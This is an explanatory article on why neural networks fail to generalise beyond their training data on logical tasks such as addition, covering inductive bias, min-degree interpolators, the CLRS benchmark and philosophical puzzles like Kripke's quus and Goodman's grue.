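# Inductive bias and explainability in neural networks that must generalise beyond their training data on logical and algorithmic tasks

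## Logical tasks and how networks are tested on them

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from instructions written for that task. Neural networks have done well at recognising images and continuing text, tasks for which nobody could write the instructions, but they are less reliable on tasks that follow exact rules. For example, a network that has learned addition from numbers of a certain size will often add other numbers of that size almost without error. It will then get most sums wrong when the numbers are larger or come from a different range, even though the rule for addition is the same.

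Out-of-distribution generalisation means giving right answers on inputs unlike the training examples. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so success depends on the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one of those rules over the others. Learning a wrong rule is hard to prevent, and it is also hard to explain because the network stores the rule in thousands or millions of numerical parameters rather than as a procedure someone could read. Addition and similar tasks are useful for studying both problems because the right answer is always known.

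### Networks and training

In mathematical terms a network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. When the task consists of text or arithmetic, each symbol (or token) first becomes a list of numbers, and the network's output is a score for every symbol that could come next in the answer. The parameters start out random, and so do the answers. A loss function then measures how far the answers on a batch of training examples lie from the right ones. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss, which indicates for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

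θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. A training run repeats this step thousands of times. The loss depends only on the training examples, so training never checks what the network does on other inputs. Two runs on the same data can end with different parameters because they start from different random values. A number called the seed determines those values.

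A network's architecture is how its parameters combine. The simplest is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number from the layer below by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. An MLP takes an input of fixed size and has separate weights for each position in that input, so what it learns about the third digit of a number does not automatically apply to the fourth.

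A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. It keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory and updates that list at every step with the same weights. This lets it take inputs of any length, but it can retain only what fits in that memory. A sequence-to-sequence network joins two recurrent networks, an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer symbol by symbol until it produces an end marker.

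The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all positions of the input together. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of the information at other positions, with weights that the network computes afresh for each input. A small MLP then processes each position separately. Because an average ignores order, designers usually add information about each symbol's position, and the way they do this considerably affects performance on arithmetic.

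### What makes a task logical

Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, proposed the name "logical tasks" for the tasks on which networks show this weakness. Their definition has three parts. Symbols represent the inputs and outputs, and there are finitely many kinds of symbol, though they may combine in endless ways. A finite number of rules relates the symbols to one another and, in the ideal case, holds for every example. An algorithm uses the rules to determine the output unambiguously from the input.

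The symbols get their meaning only from the task. Shuffling the ten numerals in an addition task, so that 7 stands for three and 3 for eight, leaves its structure unchanged. Earlier training on text with ordinary numerals is then of little help to a network, which is why Fujisawa and Kanai remark that arbitrary symbols hinder pre-training, where a network is first trained on a large body of general data.

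Taken literally, the definition covers almost any computation on strings of symbols, since almost all of them have finite rules and an algorithm. It includes NP-hard problems, for which every known method needs an enormous search in the worst case. Fujisawa and Kanai even count text generation, whose rules nobody could list in full. They therefore restrict their attention to tasks with a white-box algorithm, meaning one short enough that people can write it down in ordinary language or a programming language and carry it out in practice. Long addition qualifies because its procedure fits on half a page, and anyone can use it to check both an answer and the steps that led to it. A trained network is also an algorithm in the broad sense, but it does not qualify because a person could not follow its millions of operations. Fujisawa and Kanai concede that this boundary is relative and qualitative.

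Examples of logical tasks come from several areas of machine learning. They include addition and other arithmetic, as well as binary operation tables, in which a network sees some entries of a table of the form a ∘ b = c and must fill in the others. The operation may be addition or a polynomial, with results taken modulo a fixed number. Sudoku is another example, and a version with handwritten digits combines it with image recognition. SCAN is a data set of commands that a model must translate into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. It tests whether the model can handle new combinations of familiar words. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation that the solver must apply to a new grid. In grid worlds, an agent must reach a goal among obstacles by a series of moves.

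These tasks differ in whether their size is limited, which matters for testing. A binary operation table is finite, so a network could in principle be shown all of it, and a standard Sudoku always has 81 cells, but the numbers in an addition problem can be of any length.

### Why a few rules are enough for addition

Take 478 + 256. The units column holds 8 and 6, which make 14: write 4 and carry 1. The tens column holds 7 and 5, and with the carry they make 13: write 3 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734. Every step has the same form. It takes two digits and an incoming carry, and it returns one digit and an outgoing carry:

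(8, 6, 0) → (4, 1)
(7, 5, 1) → (3, 1)
(4, 2, 1) → (7, 0)

Column addition can be written as 200 rules, one for each combination of two digits and a carry (10 × 10 × 2). With leading zeros allowed, there are 10^20 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers and 10^200 pairs of hundred-digit numbers. The same 200 rules, plus the instruction to move one column to the left and stop when the digits run out, are enough to add any of these pairs. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses a table of 242 entries, which also includes the columns where one or both numbers have no digit left and is likewise valid at any length.

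Seeing all 200 rules in training does not guarantee that a network can apply them to sums written with more digits. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which together use every rule. Averaged over five seeds, the network got 92 per cent of these sums completely right. It got only 0.08 per cent right when he wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, as 049+007 instead of 49+07, and 0.02 per cent on genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. A single-layer network is a weak learner, so the result does not establish a limit on larger ones. It does show that knowing the individual column facts is different from having a procedure that applies them in any column.

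### The addition experiment of 2022

Fujisawa and Kanai used addition to compare the three architectures. They drew 40,000 training pairs with both numbers between 500 and 1500, about 4 per cent of the million or so possible pairs, and another 5,000 pairs from the same range for validation. The test set contained 50,000 pairs with both numbers between 0 and 2500 and at least one of them outside the training range. Training and test numbers all have at most four digits, so the two sets differ far more in the range of values than in the length of the numbers.

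Each network received a sum as a string of separate symbols and had to produce the digits of the answer. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Fujisawa and Kanai trained all three networks for 100 passes through the data and tested the version of each that did best in validation. The table gives the means over ten trials per architecture, with standard deviations in brackets.

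| Network | Parameters | Validation, exact match | Test, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.3 million | 6.91% (0.48) | 0.97% (0.08) |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 3.3 million | 99.92% (0.20) | 1.34% (0.64) |
| Transformer | 3.2 million | 85.99% (5.63) | 13.45% (3.26) |

Accuracy inside the training range was a poor guide to accuracy beyond it. The MLP failed even inside the range. The sequence-to-sequence network got almost all new sums right inside the range but almost none outside it. The transformer made far more mistakes inside the range, yet got ten times as many sums right outside it as the sequence-to-sequence network did. Anyone choosing between the three on validation accuracy would have picked the sequence-to-sequence network.

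The transformer succeeded only when the sum of the two numbers was between 1000 and 3000, the smallest and largest sums that the training data could contain (500 + 500 and 1500 + 1500). Fujisawa and Kanai suggest that this is because producing a number outside this range never helps to reduce the loss during training. This is plausible because every training answer had four digits and all but 3000 began with 1 or 2, so training never required a three-digit answer or one that began with 4.

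However, a familiar sum did not guarantee a correct answer. About 52 per cent of the possible pairs in the test region have sums between 1000 and 3000. A network that was right on all of these pairs and no others would therefore have scored 52 per cent, roughly four times the transformer's score. These pairs include 2200 + 300, which has a familiar total, but no training number began with 2 or was below 500.

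Fujisawa and Kanai found that the successful part of the band changed with the random seed, even when the architecture and the range of the data stayed the same. Their published code, *addition experiment*, does not fix the seed, so a reader who runs it should expect a somewhat different network. They also repeated the experiment with training numbers from 500 to 2500 and test numbers up to 5500. Behaviour close to the training square became stable, but further out, unstable patches appeared where the sum exceeded 5000, the new training maximum. This suggests that the sharp upper limit in the first experiment is not a general law. Most answers outside the training range were still wrong.

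### The mistakes

Fujisawa and Kanai plotted the transformer's predictions against the true sums and found patterns in its wrong answers. Many differed from the true sum by 1 in one or more decimal places, such as by 100 or by 100 − 10, which they interpreted as carrying errors. Others were missing the last digit, as 173 would be for 1734, because the network had produced the end marker too early.

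A missed carry into the thousands produces an error of exactly 1000, but so can other faults. If the network answers 2200 when the true sum is 3200, for example, the cause could just as well be that almost no training answer began with 3. The pattern of errors narrows down what went wrong but doesn't identify which computation inside the network produced it.

In the same study, Fujisawa and Kanai tested GPT-NeoX, a large language model with 20 billion parameters trained on a broad collection of text, without training it further. They asked it 100,000 questions of the form "What is a + b?", with numbers of 1 to 100 digits and all lengths equally common. It answered 650 correctly. Another 32,819 answers consisted of digits but were wrong, and 66,531 were wrong and contained something other than digits. The last figure mixes failures to add with failures to reply in the expected form, so the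 0.65 per cent success rate understates what the model could do with short numbers. If the two lengths in each question were independent, only about 4 per cent of the questions had both numbers at 20 digits or fewer.

GPT-NeoX's training text included mathematics exercises in which the answers to additions and subtractions had up to about 20 digits, and its errors became large from about that length. Its numerical answers also tended to stay between 10^10 and 10^45 when the true sums were far greater. Fujisawa and Kanai concluded that more data would only raise the length at which a network fails, whereas people can add numbers of any length without having practised on huge ones.

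### What has changed since

These results describe the situation in 2022, and the boundary has since moved. In *AI-rithmetic*, published in early 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues asked several commercial models to add two numbers of equal length, up to 100 digits, and to give only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except one that could run program code, and even that one made some errors. Most mistakes were again recognisable. The model had either shifted one number against the other before adding or carried wrongly in a column whose digits add up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

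By the end of October 2026, the best models were close to perfect on a harder set. Mohsenvand posed 220 problems, sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits, and gave the models ample room to write out their working. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. These results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier test, which asked for only the answer.

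A small network can also generalise much further than the 2022 experiment suggests if it is trained on the working as well as the answers. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a network of 8,900 parameters on the complete steps of 225 decimal sums of numbers with at most three digits. They found no errors up to 2,450 digits, where the computer's memory ran out. This does not prove that the network is right at every length, but it is evidence that a network need not fail just beyond the lengths it was trained on.

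The experiments leave three questions open. What determines a network's answers on inputs unlike those it has seen, given that the examples alone do not? How can we design a network, or its training, so that these answers are correct? And when the answers are wrong, as they were for most of the sums in 2022, how can we explain them?

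## What it means to generalise outside the training distribution

A test input can fall outside the training distribution because it is a larger number or a longer string than any in the training data, or because it combines familiar parts in a new way. A network that handles one of these cases may fail on another. Researchers often call all of them "extrapolation".

### Risk inside and outside the training distribution

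The training distribution, D_tr, gives the probability with which each possible example, an input x with its right answer y, enters the training set. The test examples have a distribution of their own, D_te. Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, define the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk of a model h as its average loss over the test distribution:

R_te(h) = E_(x,y)~D_te [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

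E is the average over examples from D_te, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. Experimenters estimate the risk from a finite sample.

Hashemi and colleagues say that a model generalises out of distribution (OOD) if its risk on the test distribution stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution. For logical tasks this definition is too lenient on its own, because a network that is wrong almost everywhere also satisfies it. The MLP in the 2022 addition experiment got almost every sum wrong both inside and outside the training range, so the gap between its two risks was small even though it had not learned to add.

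Two distributions can also differ only in how often they produce each input. If small sums are common in training and large ones rare, a test with mostly large sums is OOD, but enough training data would cover it. Generalising is harder when a test input cannot occur in training. The risk on the training distribution depends only on a model's answers to inputs that can occur there, so two models that agree on all those inputs have the same risk, even if they disagree everywhere else. If training contains only sums with numbers between 500 and 1500, even unlimited data would not distinguish two models that differ only on other sums.

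### The meanings of extrapolation

The table separates the main senses of the word.

| Sense | What is new in the test input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the range | A value below the smallest or above the largest in training | Training numbers run from 500 to 1500; the test includes 2200 + 300 |
| Outside the convex hull | It is not a weighted average of training inputs | Training numbers run from 500 to 1500 but no pair totals more than 2000; the test includes 1400 + 1400 |
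| New combination | Familiar parts that never occurred together | Training sums have 7s and 5s in the tens column, but never both at once |
| Longer input | More symbols | 049+007 after training on 49+07 |
| Larger values | Greater magnitudes at the same length | Lists of ten numbers up to 100 in training, up to 1,000 in the test |
| Adversarial change | A small change that someone picks to cause an error | A list's largest number is 4.0, and an attacker nudges another entry from 3.9 to 3.99 |

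The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a network interpolates when its input lies inside the convex hull of the training set and extrapolates when it lies outside. They argue that this distinction is a poor indicator of whether a network will succeed.

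Balestriero and colleagues rely partly on a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training set only if the set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion, although the theorem strictly concerns the limit of very many dimensions. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A trained image network represented each picture by 512 numbers, and they kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The share of test pictures inside the training hull was 90 per cent with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. Since image networks perform well, they conclude that extrapolation, in the sense of handling points outside the hull, is normal. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also points out that it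 occurs even when training and test examples come from the same distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test samples lay inside the hull of the training samples. But being inside the hull again predicted accuracy poorly, and closeness to the training data predicted it better.

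Neither measure is much use for symbols. A string of d bits is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and every corner lies outside the hull of the others. This is because an average of bits is 0 or 1 only if all the bits are the same, so no average of other strings can equal the original string. The same is true of decimal digits in a common encoding that represents each digit as nine zeros and a single 1 marking its value. Every new sum is then outside the hull, including the sums between 500 and 1500 that the sequence-to-sequence network almost always got right. The same sums lie inside the hull if we instead plot the two numbers being added as a point on a plane.

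Closeness to training examples can be a poor guide to the answer for a new input, because similar inputs can have different answers. The parity of a bit string is whether its number of ones is even or odd. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so a string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite parity.

For algorithmic tasks, Hashemi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of out-of-distribution generalisation. Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than those in training, with entries from the same range. Value generalisation means success on inputs of the same length that contain magnitudes not seen in training. Adversarial generalisation means the risk stays low even under the worst change an attacker can make within a fixed limit.

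Their inputs are lists of numbers, so length and magnitude can vary separately. In decimal addition the two are tied together, because larger numbers need more digits. Shintani's test added leading zeros, which made the numbers longer without changing their values, and accuracy collapsed. Adversarial tests need particular care in logical tasks because a small change to the input can alter the right answer, so the tester has to work it out again after each change. For example, some of the numbers 3, 5 and 9 add up to 8, but none of the numbers 3, 6 and 9 do.

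Testing a network on randomly held-out entries of a finite table measures in-distribution generalisation. Addition modulo 97, which keeps only the remainder after division by 97, has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. If a network trains on a random half of them, each entry in the other half is new to it but was just as likely to be chosen for training. Networks can learn to answer these held-out entries correctly, sometimes long after they have memorised the training half. Fujisawa and Kanai take this as a sign that a transformer can acquire a complete algorithm, while noting that the data are finite.

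### Why examples cannot settle the rule

The argument that a network's answers outside its training data depend on something other than those data is short:

1. Every training set is finite.
2. If a task has unlimited inputs, infinitely many functions give the right answer on every training example.
3. The examples provide no reason to prefer one of these functions, since all of them get every example right.
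4. A network that has fitted the examples still gives some answer to every other input, so something besides the examples must determine which function it computes.

A network's inductive bias determines which function it learns when more than one fits the training data. For example, changing the sum of any pair of numbers missing from an addition training set gives a different function that still fits all the data. Fujisawa and Kanai likewise observe that a finite set of equations cannot determine the sums of all integers.

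The difficulty also arises when the number of possible inputs is finite. Suppose the training set gives the answer, 0 or 1, for every three-bit string except 110 and 111. Four functions fit, one for each way of filling the two gaps. On each missing string, two of them give 0 and two give 1. With ten-bit strings and 1,000 of the 1,024 in the training set, about 17 million functions fit (2^24), and they are still evenly divided on each of the 24 missing strings. A learner that treated all these functions alike would have no basis for choosing between 0 and 1 on any missing string.

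The computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew this conclusion in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias in this sense is necessary for learning, not a defect. The definition covers both the designer's choice of architecture and accidents such as the random starting values, which in work from 2022 affected which sums outside the training range the network got right.

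A finite training set can be enough if the learner is suitably restricted. Suppose a learner considers only functions of the form f(a, b) = pa + qb + r. The three examples 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1 force r = 0, p = 1 and q = 1, and the learner will then add any two numbers correctly. A learner that can only apply one table of column rules from right to left has to see each of the 200 rules once. In both cases, the examples are sufficient because of a restriction chosen by the learner's designer. A wrong restriction is just as harmful, because it can rule out the correct function, as the first learner's restriction rules out multiplication.

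### Plus, quus and grue

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous example of a function that competes with addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum this person has worked out agrees with both plus and quus, but for 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's imaginary sceptic asks whether any fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic does not doubt that 68 and 57 make 125, and is not asking how anyone could know what the person meant.

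For a trained network, part of this puzzle disappears, because the parameters fix its answer to 68 + 57 and we can run the network to find out what that answer is. But the examples still don't determine which function the network computes. There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, and a network that gets all of them right may still compute quus or any of countless similar functions. The sequence-to-sequence network of 2022 behaved much like this. It agreed with plus almost everywhere between 500 and 1500 and almost nowhere outside that range, although its wrong answers, unlike those of quus, were not all the same number.

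Further testing only moves the threshold. Papazov and colleagues found no errors in sums of up to 2,450 digits, which rules out functions that depart from addition on the sums they tested, but not functions that depart from it only on longer sums. Kripke's question also applies to a network's mistakes, because its answers are compatible both with adding badly and with computing some other function perfectly.

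A learner that prefers simple rules would choose plus over quus, which needs a condition, a threshold and an arbitrary constant. That preference is itself an inductive bias, so the learner still depends on one. Preferring simple rules also requires a measure of simplicity, and an example that the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1940s suggests that any such measure depends on the language used to describe the rules.

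In Goodman's example, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after 2050. Grue seems contrived to English speakers because they need a date to define it. Speakers who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would likewise need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

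According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Nelson Goodman*, learning from experience requires a distinction between predicates we may project onto new cases and predicates we may not. We cannot draw this distinction by banning every concept that refers to a time, because, as the encyclopedia's supplement *Projectibility* notes, "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" refers to a time and can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

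The same reversal works in arithmetic. Let x ⊞ y be 5 when both numbers are less than 57, and x + y otherwise. In a language whose basic operations are ⊕ and ⊞, quus is just ⊕, while plus must be defined as "x ⊕ y if both numbers are less than 57, and x ⊞ y otherwise".

*The New Riddle of Induction*, an online essay, replies to Goodman that a neutral perspective exists and that reasoners can think it likely, though not certain, that theirs is the neutral one. Another reply comes from the theory of computation. Attaching a translator of fixed length turns a program in one general-purpose language into a program in another, so the choice of language can change the length of the shortest description only by a limited amount. But this limit helps little here, because the descriptions of plus and quus differ by only a few symbols and a translator is much longer than that.

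How simple a rule is for a network depends on the network's architecture, the encoding of its inputs and its training procedure, so a rule that is simple in English may not be simple for the network. For example, "apply the same rule in every column" is a short instruction, but an MLP must learn the rule separately for each column.

### Measuring generalisation on the CLRS benchmark

Underdetermination limits what testing can show, because researchers usually choose between trained networks by their scores on validation examples from the training distribution. These scores cannot distinguish two networks that differ only outside that distribution.

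The CLRS benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether networks can generalise to larger inputs than those they trained on. It covers 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Each task is represented as a graph, a set of nodes that may be connected by edges. Networks train on graphs of 16 nodes and are tested on graphs of 64. The training data also include the intermediate steps of each algorithm as optional hints.

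In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) studied the benchmark using graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using messages from other nodes. Mahdavi and colleagues left the hints out of most experiments because they had found that average test scores were higher without them. Other researchers had found that in image classification, accuracy on new distributions often rises with accuracy on the training distribution, but Mahdavi and colleagues found no such pattern on the benchmark. On the task of finding articulation points, which are nodes whose removal splits a graph, all four of their architectures scored 100 per cent in validation and between 70 and 89 per cent on the larger test graphs. On sorting, all four again scored 100 per cent in validation, but scored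 between 10 and 17 per cent on the test.

Networks with the same architecture also had similar validation scores but very different test scores. Those trained on the matrix chain order task all reached 99.5 per cent in validation, but some scored around 60 per cent on the test and others around 80 per cent. On another task, the test score rose from about 30 to above 90 per cent after the validation score was already almost perfect, so stopping training when validation stopped improving would have produced a much worse network.

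Part of the drop in performance on larger graphs came from how the benchmark labels nodes. It gives node i of n the number (i − 1)/n, so neighbouring labels are 1/16 apart in training and 1/64 apart in the test. One network performed depth-first search (DFS), which follows each path as far as it goes before turning back, perfectly on 16-node graphs. It failed on the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph. This smaller graph was of a familiar kind, but its labels ran from 0 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 1. Mahdavi and colleagues then used sorted random labels for about half of the training graphs. The average test score over seven tasks in which order matters rose from 60.47 to 66.18 per cent, so the labels explained only some of the errors.

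The benchmark also changes the number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node at the same time. Its generator usually includes each possible edge with a probability of one half, so a node has about 7.5 neighbours in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. To separate the effects, Mahdavi and colleagues built graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One test increased the number of nodes from 16 to 32 with four neighbours each, and another kept 32 nodes and increased the number of neighbours per node from four to eight. The table gives the percentage of nodes with the right answer and, in brackets, the percentage of graphs in which every node was right.

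| Algorithm | Twice the nodes | Twice the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.92 (97.77) | 100.00 (100.00) |
| Depth-first search | 81.76 (3.67) | 98.91 (81.57) |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 95.33 (53.20) | 85.72 (4.47) |
| Floyd–Warshall (all shortest paths) | 64.51 (0.00) | 51.98 (0.00) |
| Mean of nine algorithms | 87.85 (50.75) | 86.92 (57.77) |

Performance fell on depth-first search mainly because the graphs were larger, and on Prim's algorithm mainly because nodes had more neighbours, so a single OOD score would hide what went wrong. The stricter count also matters for exact rules, since a search with one wrong step in five is incorrect. Some low scores arose because the network had never learned the task, not because it failed to generalise. On Kruskal's algorithm, which also finds a minimum spanning tree, the network got 61.66 per cent of nodes right on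 the larger graphs and only 62.22 per cent in validation.

Random graphs of the same density are also very similar, which makes them poor training data. On a tree, only one path leads from the root to each node, so breadth-first and depth-first search give identical outputs, and a training set of trees would not determine which algorithm the network should learn. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 graphs raised the average test score from 60.93 to 69.23 per cent, the largest gain that Mahdavi and colleagues reported. With the new labels and a combination of two architectures, the score reached 74.33 per cent. More recently, Hashemi and colleagues reported that a form of attention built on maxima gave better length and value generalisation than standard attention on eleven combinatorial tasks.

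Even a high score on larger graphs can mislead if the test graphs are too similar. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a graph, and one of the combined networks scored 98.69 per cent at finding bridges in the benchmark's test. Most of those bridges lay on chains of nodes that hung off a well-connected core. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 pairs of graphs, each with two dense clusters. In one graph, a single edge joined the clusters, so it was a bridge. The other graph had a second connecting edge, so the first was no longer a bridge. Random guessing would get both graphs right in 25 per cent of pairs. The network did so in seven pairs, or 0.70 per cent, which suggests that it nearly always gave the same answer for both graphs or got both wrong.

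## Why gradient descent settles on low-degree rules

For functions of bits, researchers can often predict which of the many functions that fit the training data a network will learn. Several kinds of network learn something close to the one that relies least on products of many bits. This function is often wrong on inputs missing from the training data, and researchers can calculate its wrong answers in advance with a little algebra.

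### One part of the domain seen, the rest unseen

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of inductive bias by training a network on every string of d bits outside a held-out set U, each labelled with its right answer. The test measures the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk on strings from U. The network gets every string outside U right, so a shortage of ordinary examples or of parameters cannot explain its mistakes in U.

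### Degree and the min-degree interpolator

The algebra is simplest if each bit is +1 or −1, with −1 in the role of the usual 1. The product of several bits is then their parity, with +1 for even and −1 for odd. Every function of such bits has exactly one expansion as a weighted sum of products, called its Fourier–Walsh expansion:

f(x) = Σ_T c(T) · (product of the bits in T)

The sum runs over all sets T of bits, including the empty set, which gives the constant term. To find the coefficient c(T), multiply f(x) by the product of the bits in T and average over all strings. No powers appear because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. The majority of three votes, for example, is

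Maj(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2

The degree of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, which is 3 for majority. The degree profile lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from highest to lowest. For majority it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). Abbe and colleagues rank functions by the first entry in their profiles, smallest first, and use each later entry only to break ties in the earlier ones.

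The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest-ranked profile among those that fit the training data. It is unique because the average of two different interpolators with the same profile is another interpolator with a lower-ranked profile.

### Three small examples

Suppose voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. At least one of x1 and x2 is then +1, so (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 in every example. Adding any multiple of this product to the majority function leaves the training answers unchanged. Adding x3/2 times the product cancels the term x1x2x3 and gives the min-degree interpolator:

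g(x) = (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2

This function has more terms than majority, and its squared coefficients add up to 2 instead of 1. It still ranks lower because its degree profile, (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0), begins with 0. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, g reduces to 2x3 − 1. If we read only the sign of the output, voter 3 alone decides the election in this case.

XOR, the parity of two bits, is the product x1x2. If training never includes (−1, −1), every training example satisfies (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0, which expands to x1x2 = x1 + x2 − 1. The right-hand side has degree 1 and fits every training example.

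For the parity of three bits, suppose training includes only strings with at most one −1. At least one bit in every pair is then +1, so the same substitution works for any pair:

x1x2x3 = (x1 + x2 − 1)x3 = x1x3 + x2x3 − x3 = x1 + x2 + x3 − 2

The table shows what the three interpolators give on the unseen inputs.

| Task | Unseen input | Right answer | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | +1 |
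| Majority | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| XOR | (−1, −1) | +1 | −3 |
| Parity of three | Any string with two −1s | +1 | −3 |
| Parity of three | (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | −5 |

The last answer has the right sign only by accident, because the interpolator is positive when all three bits are +1 and negative for every other string.

### What trained networks learn

The hypothesis that networks favour low degrees came from experiments on pointer value retrieval (PVR), a 2021 benchmark in which the first few bits, read as a binary number, select a window of later bits. The answer is a fixed function of that window, such as its parity or majority. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) kept one bit at +1 throughout training and let it vary in the test.

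In one example, a one-bit pointer, x1, selects x2x3 when it is +1 and x3x4 when it is −1. If x2 is always +1 in training, x2x3 equals x3 there. A network that uses x3 in place of x2x3 will be wrong whenever x1 is +1 and x2 is −1. Half its mean squared error then equals the influence of x2, which is the probability that flipping x2 changes the right answer and is one half in this example.

In the main experiment, each string had 11 bits, three of which formed the pointer, and the function was majority. Abbe and colleagues froze each of the other eight bits in turn and averaged 40 runs. The errors of the MLP and the transformer were close to the influence of the frozen bit. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that uses MLPs in place of attention, had larger errors. Training included the missing vote patterns in other windows, so a learner that applied one rule to every window could have handled them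 correctly.

In their 2024 study, Abbe and colleagues tested the general prediction on 15-bit strings with an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other. They trained it on all the seen strings, repeated each experiment ten times, and calculated the learned function's coefficients from its outputs on all 32,768 possible strings.

| Right function | Unseen part | Min-degree interpolator |
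|---|---|---|
| x1x2 − 1.25x2x3 + 1.5x1x3 | x1x2x3 = −1 | x3 − 1.25x1 + 1.5x2 |
| x1x2 | x1 = x2 = −1 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
| x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 + … + x15x1x2 | x1 = x2 = x3 = −1 | The same, but with x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1 in place of x1x2x3 |

The transformer learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator in all three cases. The third case tests symmetry, because shifting every bit one place around the circle leaves the right function unchanged but changes the min-degree interpolator. The transformer learned the less symmetric function. It did the same with the three-voter majority hidden among 40 bits, for which Abbe and colleagues used 32,768 sample strings.

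### Why low-degree terms win

The clearest explanation comes from random-feature models. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns:

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ_i a_i · σ(w_i · x + b_i)

The weights w_i and b_i are random, with a typical size of 1/√d. The function σ is the non-linear activation function, and the a_i are the N trainable weights. If the a_i start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error reaches the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared a_i.

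A product of k input bits enters each feature through a product of k random weights, so its typical coefficient is about d^(−k/2). The model can produce a degree-k term of ordinary size only by making up for this factor, which requires squared trainable weights that add up to about d^k. The total for a function g is therefore roughly

cost(g) = Σ_T c(T)² · d^(number of bits in T)

For large d, each further degree multiplies the cost by d, so the cheapest interpolator is the one with the lowest degree profile.

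For XOR with 15 bits, ignoring constant factors, x1x2 has a penalty of 15² = 225, while x1 + x2 − 1 has a penalty of 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. Because penalties grow with the squares of the coefficients, the solution with the lowest total penalty is a mixture with about 12 per cent of x1x2. That share falls to about 5 per cent with 40 bits, but with only two bits the penalties are 4 and 5, so the preference disappears. This rough calculation agrees with the experiments, in which the random-feature model kept less of x1x2 with 40 bits than with 15.

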